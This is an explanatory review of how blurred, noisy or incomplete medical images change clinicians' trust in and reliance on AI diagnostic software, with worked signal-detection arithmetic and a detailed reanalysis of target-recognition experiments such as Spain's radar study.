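# How poor image quality changes clinicians' reliance on AI support in medical imaging

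## What image quality, trust, reliance and compliance mean

AI diagnostic support is software that analyses a medical image and gives a finding, mark, score or diagnosis to a person, who makes the final decision. Clinicians use it with X-rays, ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina and skin. Some of these images are blurred, noisy, badly exposed or incomplete. A poor image can make both the clinician's own reading and the software's output less accurate, and it leaves the clinician less able to check one against the other.

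A doctor in an emergency department has a breathless patient who moved during his chest X-ray, so the lower lungs are blurred. The software has drawn a box over the right lung base, labelled "possible pneumonia" with a score of 78%. Inside the box she sees a grey haze that could be infection or blur from the movement. On a sharp image she could check the software's finding against the lung itself, but here she has to decide whether to give antibiotics without that check. A study could measure her opinion of the software, her decision about antibiotics, or whether she would have made the same decision if the box had been wrong. These are different things, but researchers have often measured one and written about another.

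### Degraded images

Image quality is how well an image shows what a clinician needs to see to make a diagnosis, so it depends on the task. A grainy chest film may be good enough to show a misplaced feeding tube, but a sharp one is useless for finding fluid at the lung bases if it leaves them out.

Many faults in radiography are geometric. *Image Reject Patterns in Computed Radiography*, an audit of a Ghanaian radiology department, attributes 86.5% of rejected images to cut-off anatomy, wrong positioning or a badly centred beam. Exposure errors, movement and artefacts made up the rest. One chest film had faint dark bands across the lungs, probably because the imaging plate still held traces of an earlier exposure. *Enhancing patient safety through radiograph rejection analysis* notes that movement matters more in children, who find it harder to keep still. These audits show what kinds of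 fault occur, but they are a poor guide to what reaches the software because they count the images that staff threw away.

A characteristic fault of ultrasound is the acoustic shadow, a dark band that hides whatever lies behind bone, gas or stones because they block the sound. In retinal photography, the eye itself often degrades the image. A cataract clouds the view, and *The Assessment of Retinal Image Quality Using a Non-Mydriatic Fundus Camera* also links poor photographs to artificial lenses, possibly because their front surface reflects light into the camera. *Artificial intelligence-based quantification of retinal microvascular biomarkers from fundus photography* lists poor focus, uneven lighting and an incomplete field as further faults. A skin photograph, which a patient or nurse may take with a phone, can be out of focus, have flash glare across the lesion, or have a colour cast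 that hides redness.

Researchers measure image quality in several ways, and the results may not agree. *Assessment of Image Quality in Digital Radiographs Submitted for Hip Dysplasia Screening*, a veterinary study, separates physical measurement from methods that use observers. Physical measurement covers properties such as noise and the preservation of fine detail. In psychophysical tests, observers look for small, faint details in images of a test object. In visual grading, readers score real clinical images. In *Evaluation of image quality in pediatric portable chest radiographs*, for example, readers rated from 1 to 5 how well they could see structures such as the main bronchi and the small airways.

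Measured and perceived image quality tend to rise together, but at different rates on different equipment. *Comparison of Conventional Hand Examination on Six Optimised DR Systems* found a clear correlation between the two within each of six digital X-ray systems. As radiation dose changed, the ratio between the slopes of the visual and technical scores ranged from 0.13 on one system to 1.27 on another. A technical score is therefore an uncertain guide to how bad an image looks to a clinician. Neither score directly measures whether the image is good enough for an algorithm.

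### How the advice reaches the reader

A mark is a box around a suspicious area or an arrow pointing to it. A heatmap colours the image according to how strongly each region influenced the software's output. A score gives a probability or a degree of certainty, and a diagnosis may be as brief as "abnormal". When the image is poor, the form of the output affects what the reader can check. A mark or a heatmap directs her to a particular area, where she may or may not find something, while a diagnosis alone leaves her to search the whole image. A score of 78% is less helpful than it seems, because it is the system's confidence, which may not match its accuracy and does not necessarily fall when the image is poor.

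Studies also differ in when they show the advice. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler hid digits in visual noise and showed a red or green cue two seconds before the image. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (2009), Spain showed students a simulated radar image for one second and displayed the advice after it had vanished, so they could not look again. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Rainey, Bond and colleagues tested radiographers with extra training to write diagnoses. The radiographers first recorded their own diagnosis and the location of any abnormality, then saw a heatmap, then the AI's verdict of pathology or no pathology.

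Researchers can see whether AI advice changed a clinician's reading of an image if the clinician records a reading before seeing the advice. When the advice comes first, they have to estimate from other cases what the clinician would have concluded without it. Ordinary practice is often similar to this advice-first arrangement, with the AI's mark already on the image when the clinician opens it.

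### Trust, reliance and compliance

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. It treats reliance as behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but have no time to use it. An emergency doctor may have little trust in her software and still prescribe the antibiotics it suggests, because the patient has a fever and she has nothing better to go on.

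Another definition ties trust more closely to action. In *From resistance to reliance*, an analysis of radiologists' trust in AI, trust includes an intention to accept vulnerability based on positive expectations. Finding a link between trust and reliance is less informative under this definition, because intending to depend on something is already close to depending on it.

Trust ratings can also refer to either a single diagnosis or the system as a whole. Spain asked participants after each aided trial whether they trusted the diagnosis they had just received. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (2021), Ingram, Moreton and colleagues had people check a computer's labels for everyday photographs and told them to rate their trust in the classifier over the whole experiment so far. A single blurred image could reasonably lower someone's trust in one diagnosis without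 changing their trust in the system overall.

Reliance, in the broad sense, means letting the AI's advice shape one's decision, whatever that advice is. Compliance means giving the answer the AI advises on a case. Research on alarms uses both words more narrowly, following Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). There, compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting while it is silent. In this narrower sense, a doctor complies by ordering a scan because the software marked a nodule, and relies on the software by sending a patient home because it marked nothing.

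As Wiczorek and colleagues explain, acting on an alarm should depend on the positive predictive value, the probability that disease is present given an alarm. Acting on an all-clear should depend on the negative predictive value, the probability that disease is absent given no alarm. A single rate of "following the AI" can hide opposite changes in how doctors respond to alarms and all-clears. With blurred films, for example, a doctor might act on more of the alarms and overrule more of the all-clears, leaving her overall rate almost unchanged.

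Such a doctor has become more willing to report disease, which is different from becoming worse at seeing it. Signal detection theory distinguishes the two. Suppose that every image gives the reader some evidence for disease, and that diseased images give more on average than healthy ones, though the two groups overlap. The sensitivity index, or d-prime, is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of the spread within each group. When it is zero, the reader cannot tell the groups apart. The response criterion is the amount of evidence she requires before reporting a finding.

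A reader who detects 84% of diseased cases and wrongly reports disease in 16% of healthy ones has a d-prime of about 2. If she lowers her criterion because she is more afraid of missing disease, she might detect 93% and raise false alarms on 31%, with d-prime unchanged. If blur halves her d-prime instead and her criterion stays neutral, she detects 69% and again raises false alarms on 31%. A researcher could not tell from the false-alarm rate alone which of these had happened.

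Studies that report "compliance" have measured quite different things:

- Wiczorek and colleagues took the response criterion without any cue and subtracted the criterion after an alarm. Zero means that the alarm changed nothing.
- Spain counted the share of trials on which participants reported a target. His aid always indicated that a target could be present, and only its stated confidence varied. Someone who reported more targets on noisy images for reasons of her own would therefore count as more compliant. At 25% confidence, where a target was present on a quarter of trials, "present" is a strange way to follow the advice.
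- Ingram and colleagues counted every trial on which a participant left the classifier's label in place. That can reflect conviction, or the lack of a better idea.

Rainey and colleagues avoided the word and asked separately about agreement with the AI and willingness to change one's mind. This is safer because a reader can agree with the AI without being influenced by it.

### Telling good advice from bad

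Over-reliance is following advice that one should reject, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that one should follow. Lee and See discuss the corresponding failures as misuse and disuse. Automation bias is a tendency to favour an automated system's advice over other evidence, including one's own reading. It is better kept separate from over-reliance, although *From resistance to reliance* treats the two as the same thing. A doctor who follows well-tested software on an unreadable film will sometimes follow wrong advice, but one such error does not prove automation bias.

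The compliance difference is the share of correct advice a reader follows minus the share of incorrect advice she follows. It measures how well she separates good advice from bad. In the invented figures below, one reader sees 200 sharp and 200 blurred images, and the advice is wrong for half the images in each set.

| Images | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed | Average compliance | Compliance difference |
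|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 50% | 80 points |
| Blurred | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% | 20 points |

Blur has removed most of the reader's ability to catch the software's mistakes. Her average compliance is unchanged, so a study that reported only the average would show no effect of blur.

Clinical software is wrong less than half the time, and when errors are rare, the overall rate of following advice reveals even less about how readers handle them. Suppose the advice is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. With sharp images, a reader follows 90% of the correct advice and 10% of the incorrect advice, or 820 cases in all. If blur changes those rates to 85% and 55%, she still follows the advice in 820 cases. She now accepts 55 errors instead of 10, but the total stays the same because she also follows correct advice in 45 fewer cases.

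The compliance difference can shrink even when the reader ignores the AI. If there are only two possible answers, a reader who ignores the AI and is right on 90% of sharp images and 60% of blurred ones would produce exactly the figures in the table. She would be counted as following correct advice whenever she was right and incorrect advice whenever she was wrong. A shrinking difference therefore shows that readers are making more errors, but not that the AI caused any of them. To show that, a study needs the reader's answers without advice, either from separate cases or from a first reading of the same image.

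### Poor for the human, for the AI, or for both

Poor image quality sometimes affects only the human reader. A consultant at home may look at a compressed copy on a phone while the software has analysed the full file in the hospital. The experiments with non-clinicians resemble this case. Spain added noise to the pictures but fixed in advance how often a target accompanied each level of system confidence, and Ingram and colleagues blurred photographs when they displayed them to participants. These designs isolate the reader's uncertainty well, but the accuracy of the advice does not fall as the reader's view of the image gets worse. In a hospital, a blurred film may also make the advice less accurate.

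An image problem can affect only the AI. A detector may process images in a style absent from the software's training data, and a radiologist may hardly notice the change. She can still read the image, but the AI's advice has become worse without any visible sign.

Poor image quality often hampers both the software and the clinician, because the image never captured the information they need. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a study of software that looks for diabetic eye disease, included eyes in which a cataract impaired the view of the retina. The software could not analyse the images from about 60% of these eyes, though the groups were small (18 right eyes and 20 left). A human grader would have had the same clouded photographs.

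The emergency doctor is probably in this last position, since her patient moved during the exposure and the software analyzed the same blurred image. But the blur may not affect them equally. The software may detect a pattern too faint for her to see, or fail on an image she could have read with some effort. How far she is justified in following it depends on whether the blur impaired her reading or the software's more, and she can observe only its effect on her own.

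## When a poor image justifies following the AI, and how people may depart from that

Arithmetic can partly settle whether the emergency doctor should follow the software on a blurred film. Suppose that half of her patients have pneumonia, and that she and the software are each as accurate on sick patients as on healthy ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the software is no more likely to be wrong on the films she misreads than on the others. On clear films, she is right 90% of the time and the software is right 85% of the time.

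In 1,000 clear films, she misreads 100, and the software is right on 85 of those. The software misreads 135 of the 900 films she reads correctly. Their readings therefore differ on 220 films, and hers is right on 135 of them, or 61%, so she should keep to her own reading when they differ.

If she has only a compressed copy while the software has the original, her accuracy might fall to 70% while the software's stays at 85%. She is then right in only 29% of disagreements and should usually switch to the software's answer. But if the patient moved during the exposure, the original is blurred too, and the software's accuracy might fall to 65%. With her own accuracy still at 70%, she is right in 56% of disagreements and should again keep to her own reading.

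| Films | Doctor's accuracy | AI's accuracy | They disagree | Doctor right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 85% | 22% | 61% | 98% |
| Degraded for the doctor only | 70% | 85% | 36% | 29% | 93% |
| Degraded for both | 70% | 65% | 44% | 56% | 81% |

Under these assumptions, she should go with her own reading or the software's, whichever is more accurate on films of that quality. Finding a film hard to read is a reason to follow the software only if the software would read it more accurately than she would.

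The rule changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, model a radiologist who reports a disease when its odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a missed pneumonia is three times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics, she should treat whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 25%. Suppose blur has degraded the image for both her and the software, and the software reports pneumonia where she sees none. The chance of pneumonia is 44%, so she should prescribe the antibiotics even though her own reading is more likely to be right.

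How far a clinician should defer to the software also depends on prevalence. If only one patient in ten has pneumonia and the blur affects the clinician's reading but not the software's, then when the two disagree, the software's alarms are correct about 21% of the time and its all-clears about 96% of the time. Blur can therefore justify deferring more to the software's all-clears than to its alarms.

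### Shared errors

It is hard to justify treating the doctor's and the software's errors as independent when both read the same degraded image. For example, patient movement can blur a healthy lung base into a grey haze, which may mislead both.

On the films that are degraded for both, independent errors would make them both right on 455 in 1,000 and both wrong on 105, so their agreement would be correct 81% of the time. If the software instead misreads all 300 films that she misreads and 50 others, they agree on 950 films and are both wrong on 300, so their agreement is correct only 68% of the time. That is slightly below her 70% accuracy alone, because she is right on all 50 films where they disagree. In this case, she should never switch to the software's reading, and agreement should not reassure her. A doctor who assumed the errors were independent might take the software's agreement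 as confirmation and decide against repeating the X-ray.

Research on visual search suggests one reason why poor visibility might lead clinicians and AI to make the same errors. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe had people look for a letter T among Ls and showed each display twice, to separate chance misses from misses caused by the display itself, which should recur on a second viewing. According to Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, every search task produces chance misses, and some also produce misses tied to a particular scene or target. There is no reason to expect software to repeat a doctor's chance misses, but a lesion that is faint on the film may be hard for both to detect. This is only an analogy, since an algorithm may not make the errors that a person repeats.

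The rate at which two readers agree is a poor measure of how much they share errors, because accurate readers often agree anyway. In the example, the doctor and the software agree on 78% of clear films even though their errors have no shared cause. *A signal detection framework for interpreting behavioral similarity* instead uses the correlation between the two observers' underlying evidence, which it models separately from their accuracy and response criteria. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* estimates this kind of correlation from test cases with known answers. A hospital could do the same with its own films, but it would need a separate estimate for poor-quality ones.

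### Combining two sources of evidence

In this example, a doctor who knows only her own verdict, the AI's verdict and how accurate each usually is cannot do better than the more accurate of the two. On clear films she is more accurate, so the software would add nothing. When the AI is more accurate, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, a person can improve by always following it, which raises the question of why a doctor is involved.

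To beat both sources, she needs to know how strong the evidence is on each film, so that a strong finding from the software can outweigh a hesitant reading of her own. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe the best possible use of such information. If the two observers' evidence is independent, the ideal decision weights each observer's evidence in proportion to that observer's d-prime. The combined d-prime is the root of the summed squares:

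d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

An unbiased reader who is right 90% of the time has a d-prime of 2.56, and one who is right 85% of the time has a d-prime of 2.07. Together they reach a d-prime of 3.30, or 95% accuracy.

Shared evidence reduces this benefit. Let ρ be the correlation between the two observers' evidence among patients with the same true diagnosis. The ideal then becomes:

d′ = √[(d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρd′₁d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

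| Films | Better of the two alone | Ideal combination, independent evidence | Ideal combination, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| Degraded for the doctor only | 85% | 88% | 85% |
| Degraded for both | 70% | 74% | 71% |

As the correlation rises, the weaker observer should get less weight. That weight reaches zero when the correlation equals the smaller d-prime divided by the larger, which is 0.73 on the films degraded for both. A doctor who treated the software as an independent source despite a correlation that high would be correct about 69% of the time, slightly less often than without the software.

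Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyse this double-counting in terms of overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They find that if the overlap is more than half, and the person gives the AI full weight while ignoring the overlap, a more capable AI can make her less accurate because it gives her more evidence to count twice. Giving the AI too little weight can partly protect her, so full trust does not always produce the most accurate decisions.

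Their model also suggests why it matters whether the blur is only on the doctor's screen or in the original file. If the AI draws its evidence at random from everything available, the expected overlap equals the share of the available evidence that the doctor has. Blur on her screen alone would shrink her share and make more of the AI's evidence new to her. Blur in the original file takes evidence away from both her and the AI, so it does not necessarily reduce the overlap.

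### How people weigh the advice

People seem to make both mistakes in this model. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their performance on average. In the model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its evidence as independent of their own. Ignoring the dependence can make the AI harmful in some cases, whereas giving it too little weight could not have done so alone, because using good evidence even a little helps.

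The AI's predictions helped when the radiologists were uncertain and did harm when they were confident. They also helped when the AI was highly confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Blur that affects only the radiologist should therefore make the AI most likely to help, because it leaves her uncertain. Blur that affects both could also make the AI uncertain, so its predictions would be less likely to help. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger, because it varied the information given alongside the X-ray and not the quality of the X-ray itself.

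Bartlett and McCarley found a similar shortfall in a much simpler task. In three experiments with about 40 people each, most of them young adults, participants judged whether an image of random dots was mainly blue or mainly orange. They first saw the verdict of an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid raised their d-prime by about 0.5, but ideal use would have raised it by roughly 1.5. In the first two experiments, they would have done better by relying entirely on either the aid or their own judgment, whichever was more accurate. Showing the strength of the aid's evidence made no detectable difference, so participants made little use of the information needed to combine the aid's judgment with their own ideally. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) also reports very inefficient use of an aid, in a task closer to comparing clinical photographs.

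This kind of shortfall from ideal use can shrink simply because the aid gets worse. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable, and the two better aids improved people's discrimination. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, notes that people came closer to the ideal as the aid got worse, but only because the ideal use of a worthless aid is to ignore it. If blur makes diagnostic software less accurate, clinicians could likewise appear to use it better without having changed their behaviour.

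### Self-confidence and expectations of the AI

These experiments suggest that people often give advice too little weight, but they don't show how a poor image would change that weight. Lee and Moray's work from the early 1990s suggests that a poor image would increase it. Spain recounts that they had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and choose between manual and automatic control of its pumps and heater. Trust fell in proportion to the size of a fault in one of the pumps. In later work, published in 1994, the best predictor of whether people used the automatic control was the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in controlling the plant themselves. Trust alone did not predict it.

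A blurred image should lower a doctor's confidence in her own reading. If her trust in the software stays the same, she should follow it more often, whether its advice is right or wrong. A study that measured only trust would then find no effect of image quality, even if doctors were following the software much more often.

The prediction depends on the reader noticing that she has become less accurate. She can see that a lung base is blurred, but she may not notice that noise has hidden a small nodule elsewhere, and may feel as sure of her answer as she would with a clear film. She would then follow the AI too little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Caplin and colleagues in which, among people of equal ability, the value of AI assistance depended on how accurately they judged that ability.

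Dzindolet and colleagues proposed a similar comparison in 2001, in which a person weighs how reliable she thinks the automation is against how reliable she thinks she would be without it. They call the result the perceived utility of the automation. People rarely know either figure, so biases can distort both. One bias is what they call the perfect automation schema, an expectation that a machine will not make mistakes. Errors violate this expectation and are easy to remember, so people come to underestimate the machine and stop using it when they should keep using it.

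A doctor with this expectation would give less weight to image quality than to the software's record. She would have no reason to think that blur affects the software, and her falling confidence in herself would make her rely on it heavily. After noticing a software error, she might rely on it too little, even on films it could still read more accurately than she could. Her decisions would then depend on the order of the cases as well as the quality of each image.

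### Noticing the AI's errors

An error can damage trust only if the person detects it, and a poor image makes detection harder. Ingram and colleagues therefore hypothesized that, compared with clear images, unclear ones would lower people's trust in a classifier when it was right and raise it when it was wrong. They cite a baggage-screening experiment by Merritt and colleagues (2013), in which trust was highest when the scanner's performance was obviously good, lowest when it was obviously poor, and in between when cluttered luggage made its performance hard to judge.

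If behaviour follows the same pattern, blurred films would shrink a doctor's compliance difference.

Without feedback, she may also judge the software by how often it agrees with her. In the worked example, agreement drops from 78% on clear films to 64% when blur affects only her view. The software is as accurate as before, but she could take the drop as a sign that it has become unreliable and trust it less just when she has most reason to follow it.

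An AI's errors on clear images may do the most lasting harm to people's reliance on it. In the first of two target-detection experiments by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), one group's aid missed easy targets and the other group's aid missed difficult ones. In the second, the aid erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials, and the errors were either misses or false alarms. People who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, and they performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

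Images that are hard for people to read may not be the ones that software gets wrong. Software might misread a sharp film from an unfamiliar detector but read an ordinary blurred film well. A radiologist who saw it fail on the sharp film, which she found easy, might reasonably doubt it on the blurred one and reject good advice.

Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model of trust in automation separates a person's general disposition to trust machines from what they have learned about a particular system, and from situational trust, which varies with mood, workload and task difficulty. Ingram and colleagues, who used the model to plan their experiment, treated image quality as one of these situational influences. The model gives a reason to expect image quality to affect reliance on AI, but it does not predict whether poor images increase or decrease it. An experiment by Schwark and colleagues (2010),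 which Ingram and colleagues also cite, suggests an increase, because people were more likely to accept the advice of a letter-detection aid on harder trials.

### Doubt that the AI can see more

A doctor who cannot read an image may assume that the AI cannot read it either. There is some indirect evidence that people make this kind of assumption. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) asked radiologists to predict an AI's diagnosis of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, after showing them explanations of how it worked. They were right on 6 of 8 images on average. Their own diagnoses influenced their predictions on images where the AI was correct, but not where it was wrong. The paper also notes that people without medical training tend to expect the AI's judgement to match their own if nobody explains the AI to them. None of this tests image quality, but people who expect the AI to reach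 the same conclusion as them might also expect it to have difficulty with the same images.

This doubt would lower her trust in the advice on that film and her willingness to follow it. The doubt would be mistaken if only her copy was poor, but more reasonable if the original was poor too.

Participants in laboratory studies may have less reason than clinicians to doubt an aid when the image is poor. Bartlett and McCarley told their participants that the coloured dots were mineral samples and that the aid tested each sample's chemical properties, so a picture that was hard to judge by eye gave no reason to expect the aid to be less accurate. Clinicians cannot assume the same of software that reads the same X-ray they do, because poor image quality could affect it too.

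### Conflicting predictions

On a poor image, falling self-confidence should make people follow the AI more, and doubt about the AI's accuracy should make them follow it less. Both effects fit Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence, because the doubt could count as a loss of trust. But this makes the comparison hard to refute. If people followed the AI more, a researcher could say that self-confidence had fallen further than trust, and if they followed it less, that trust had fallen further. To test the idea, researchers need to record each reader's diagnosis, her confidence in it, and her estimate of how likely the AI is to be right about that image, all before she sees the AI's advice.

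An experiment could then show every reader the same blurred films and vary only which version the software had analysed. The researchers would tell some readers that it had analysed the sharp original, and others that it had analysed the same blurred file. To keep the advice identical without deceiving anyone, they could use films on which the software gives the same answer from both versions. Readers' self-confidence before the advice should be the same in both groups. If readers followed the software less when it had analysed the blurred file, they would be taking account of the quality of the image it analysed as well as the quality of the one they saw.

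To test the explanations based on the AI's errors, researchers could give two groups equally accurate software that makes its errors on clear films for one group and on blurred films for the other, then test both groups on new blurred films. Madhavan and colleagues' results suggest that errors on clear films would reduce reliance more. People may judge errors on easy films more harshly, or they may only notice them more often. Telling half of each group the correct answer after every film would help to separate these explanations. If both kinds of error reduced reliance equally among the people who were told, then differences in how often people notice errors would be enough to explain the result. If people expect automation to be perfect and this expectation contributes to the effect, reliance should also fall more sharply after the first known error among those who had expected perfect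 software.

In all of these experiments, researchers should measure the proportion of disagreements with the software in which readers change their answer. Disagreements become more common as images get worse, so the total number of changed answers can rise even if readers are no more willing to change their minds.

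## Experiments with noisy radar and target images

By the 1990s, military analysts had a problem much like the emergency doctor's. They used software called automatic target recognition to help them find vehicles and weapons in grainy sensor images. Its designers had hoped it would need little or no human involvement, but it was not accurate enough. Spain, who cites MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty (1994) for this history, explains that people still had to check the software's findings, reject its false alarms and search for further targets. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) reviewed ten years of research at US Army laboratories, most of it on software that assists a person rather than replacing one.

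Target detection also suits controlled experiments. Researchers who create the images know whether each one contains a target, whereas the true diagnosis behind an X-ray may be uncertain. They can control how much noise they add, and students can learn the task in minutes.

MacMillan and colleagues controlled image noise in this way, as did Entin, Entin and colleagues (1995) in *Situation awareness and human performance in target recognition*. In a pilot experiment, Entin and colleagues also varied the situation in which people made decisions, and found that expectations could raise the false-alarm rate. An aid that marks a possible target also creates an expectation, so it may lead people to report more targets without helping them see targets better.

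Professional analysts may respond in the same way. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 experts in reading radar images. When the software was more reliable, the analysts found more of the targets but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a target, though they may also have become better at recognising one. The experiment did not vary image quality, so it cannot show whether noise would strengthen this effect.

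According to Spain, Maltz and Shinar (2003) varied image quality and gave people an imperfect system that cued possible targets. The cues improved performance on poor images but worsened it on good ones. Maltz and Shinar thought the cues had added to people's workload on the good images. Spain suggests instead that people could see the system's mistakes on those images, lost trust in it, and then ignored it even when it was more accurate than they were. Maltz and Shinar did not measure trust, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. Wickens and colleagues, whom Spain also cites, similarly found that operators depended more on automated cues when the task was hard.

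### Spain's experiment

Spain designed his experiment partly to fill this gap. He recruited 115 students and excluded nine who gave the same answer throughout. Of the 106 students left, 80 had an aid and 26 did not.

The pictures imitated synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes collected by a moving aircraft. Each contained about ten small objects. Enemy vehicles and soldiers faced left and friendly ones faced right, so noise could hide which side an object belonged to even when the object was still visible. Spain added noise with Photoshop, at a setting of 100% for what he called high-quality images and 200% for low-quality ones. Participants saw 96 pictures of one quality and then 96 of the other, and either set could come first.

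Each picture stayed on the screen for one second. On three-quarters of the trials, aided participants then saw a message that a target could be present, with a stated confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%. At each level, the stated confidence matched the share of trials with a target. On the remaining trials, the aid gave no advice, and half of the pictures contained a target.

Spain also varied the aid's reputation. He told half the aided students they were using a novice system from a small technical college, with "relatively ineffective" algorithms. The other half read that theirs was an expert system from a leading military research firm, already in use in the Middle East. The two aids performed identically. Every student had to answer questions about the description correctly before starting.

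After each message, participants said whether a target was present, how confident they were, and how much they trusted the system's diagnosis, on a scale from 1 to 5. The program then told them whether their answer was right, and they gained or lost a point.

### Lower trust, higher compliance

Trust in individual diagnoses averaged 2.63 on the poor images and 2.78 on the better ones, a statistically reliable but small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. After each set of 96 images, participants also completed a longer questionnaire about the system as a whole and estimated its reliability. Neither measure differed detectably between poor and better images. All the images in a set were of the same quality, so mixed quality within a set cannot explain the lack of a difference, although participants rating the system for the second time may also have been remembering the first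 set.

Behaviour moved the other way. Compliance with the expert aid, counted as reports of a target, was higher on poor images.

| Aid's stated confidence | Expert aid, better images | Expert aid, poor images | Novice aid, better images | Novice aid, poor images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37% | 41% | 30% | 39% |
| 50% | 51% | 64% | 48% | 51% |
| 75% | 73% | 82% | 68% | about 76% |

In the dissertation's table, the compliance values for poor images seem to be one column too far to the right, and the values for 75% confidence are missing. The results given here for the expert aid on poor images come from the statistical tests in the text instead. For the novice aid, the first two values are based on the assumption that the columns shifted, and the last is an estimate from the overall averages that Spain reports.

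With the expert aid, the increases at 50% and 75% confidence were statistically reliable, but the increase at 25% was not. Spain writes that image quality made no difference with the novice aid, but he tested whether the effect of image quality varied with the aid's confidence, not whether there was any effect. If the reconstruction is right, people with the novice aid also reported more targets on poor images at every confidence level.

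Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence would explain why compliance rose as trust fell, if participants' self-confidence fell further than their trust. Spain could have tested this directly because participants rated their confidence in every decision, but he did not report how those ratings changed with image quality, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

### Following the aid, or just saying "present"

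Spain's compliance figures cannot show whether participants were following the aid or were just more willing to say "present", because the aid never advised "absent". The trials without advice offer a way to check. Spain's dissertation does not fully break down these trials, but *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, a conference paper by Spain and Bliss from the same year, reports false alarms for 41 students doing the same task. Spain and Bliss did not say whether these students were also in the dissertation's sample, so the paper may not be independent evidence.

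| Advice | False alarms, better images | False alarms, poor images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 57% | 21 points |
| 25% confident | 26% | 41% | 15 points |
| 50% confident | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| 75% confident | 63% | 81% | 18 points |

False alarms rose about as much on poor images without advice as with it, so most of the rise probably had little to do with the aid. Because aided and unaided trials were mixed, habits formed with the aid could have carried over to the unaided trials, but the dissertation's separate control group makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Across aided and unaided participants together, false alarms rose from 40% on better images to 54% on poor ones, and Spain reports no interaction between image quality and having an aid.

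A reduced ability to tell targets from friendly objects can explain part of the increase in false alarms. A person who cannot tell them apart at all, and has no preference for either answer, will raise false alarms on half of the target-free pictures. The rate in the unaided trials was slightly higher, at 57%, which suggests that participants also became more willing to say "present".

The same distinction helps to explain the results at 25% confidence. With the expert aid, the response criterion was almost the same for better and poor images (0.24 and 0.21), but participants reported targets slightly more often in the poor ones. Three-quarters of the pictures at this confidence level had no target, so when participants could no longer recognise the friendly objects, the number of false alarms rose by more than the number of correct detections fell. At 50% and 75% confidence, the criterion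 was clearly lower for poor images, falling from −0.02 to −0.35 and from −0.49 to −0.75.

Comparing aids described as expert or novice gives better evidence that the advice itself changed people's answers. On poor images with 50% confidence, participants in the dissertation reported a target on 64% of trials with the expert aid and about 51% with the novice aid. On better images the gap was only 3 points. Spain and Bliss found a similar pattern on poor images. At 50% confidence, the rates were 66% with the expert aid and 53% with the novice aid, and at 75% confidence they were 85% and 74%. The pictures and the odds of a target were the same for both aids, so only the description could have produced a systematic difference. At 25% confidence, Spain and Bliss found no reliable difference between the aids, so the expert label did not make people report more targets regardless of the advice.

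Spain attributes this to uncertainty, arguing that people who cannot judge the advice from the image rely on surface features, such as a claim of expertise. A hospital's description of its software could similarly influence a doctor with an unreadable image, although she would usually know more about the software than she could learn from one page of promotional text.

### Did participants follow the aid too much?

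Spain treated compliance as optimal when its rate equalled the aid's stated confidence. By this standard, people with the expert aid complied too often on poor images. They reported a target on 64% of trials when the aid's stated confidence was 50%, and on 82% when it was 75%.

This standard is wrong for people trying to be right as often as possible. Suppose someone cannot read the image at all and the aid gives a 75% chance of a target. If she always says "present", she is right on 75% of trials. If she says it on a random 75% of trials, she is right on only 62.5%. Saying "present" on 82% of trials would make her right about 66% of the time, so the supposed over-compliance brought participants closer to the best strategy. At 50%, either answer is equally likely to be right. At 25%, she should always say "absent", but participants with the expert aid reported a target on 41% of poor images.

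They were close to guessing on those images. Spain concludes that confidence information helped when image quality was low, because d-prime rose with the aid's confidence. But it rose only from −0.10 to 0.06 across the three levels of confidence.

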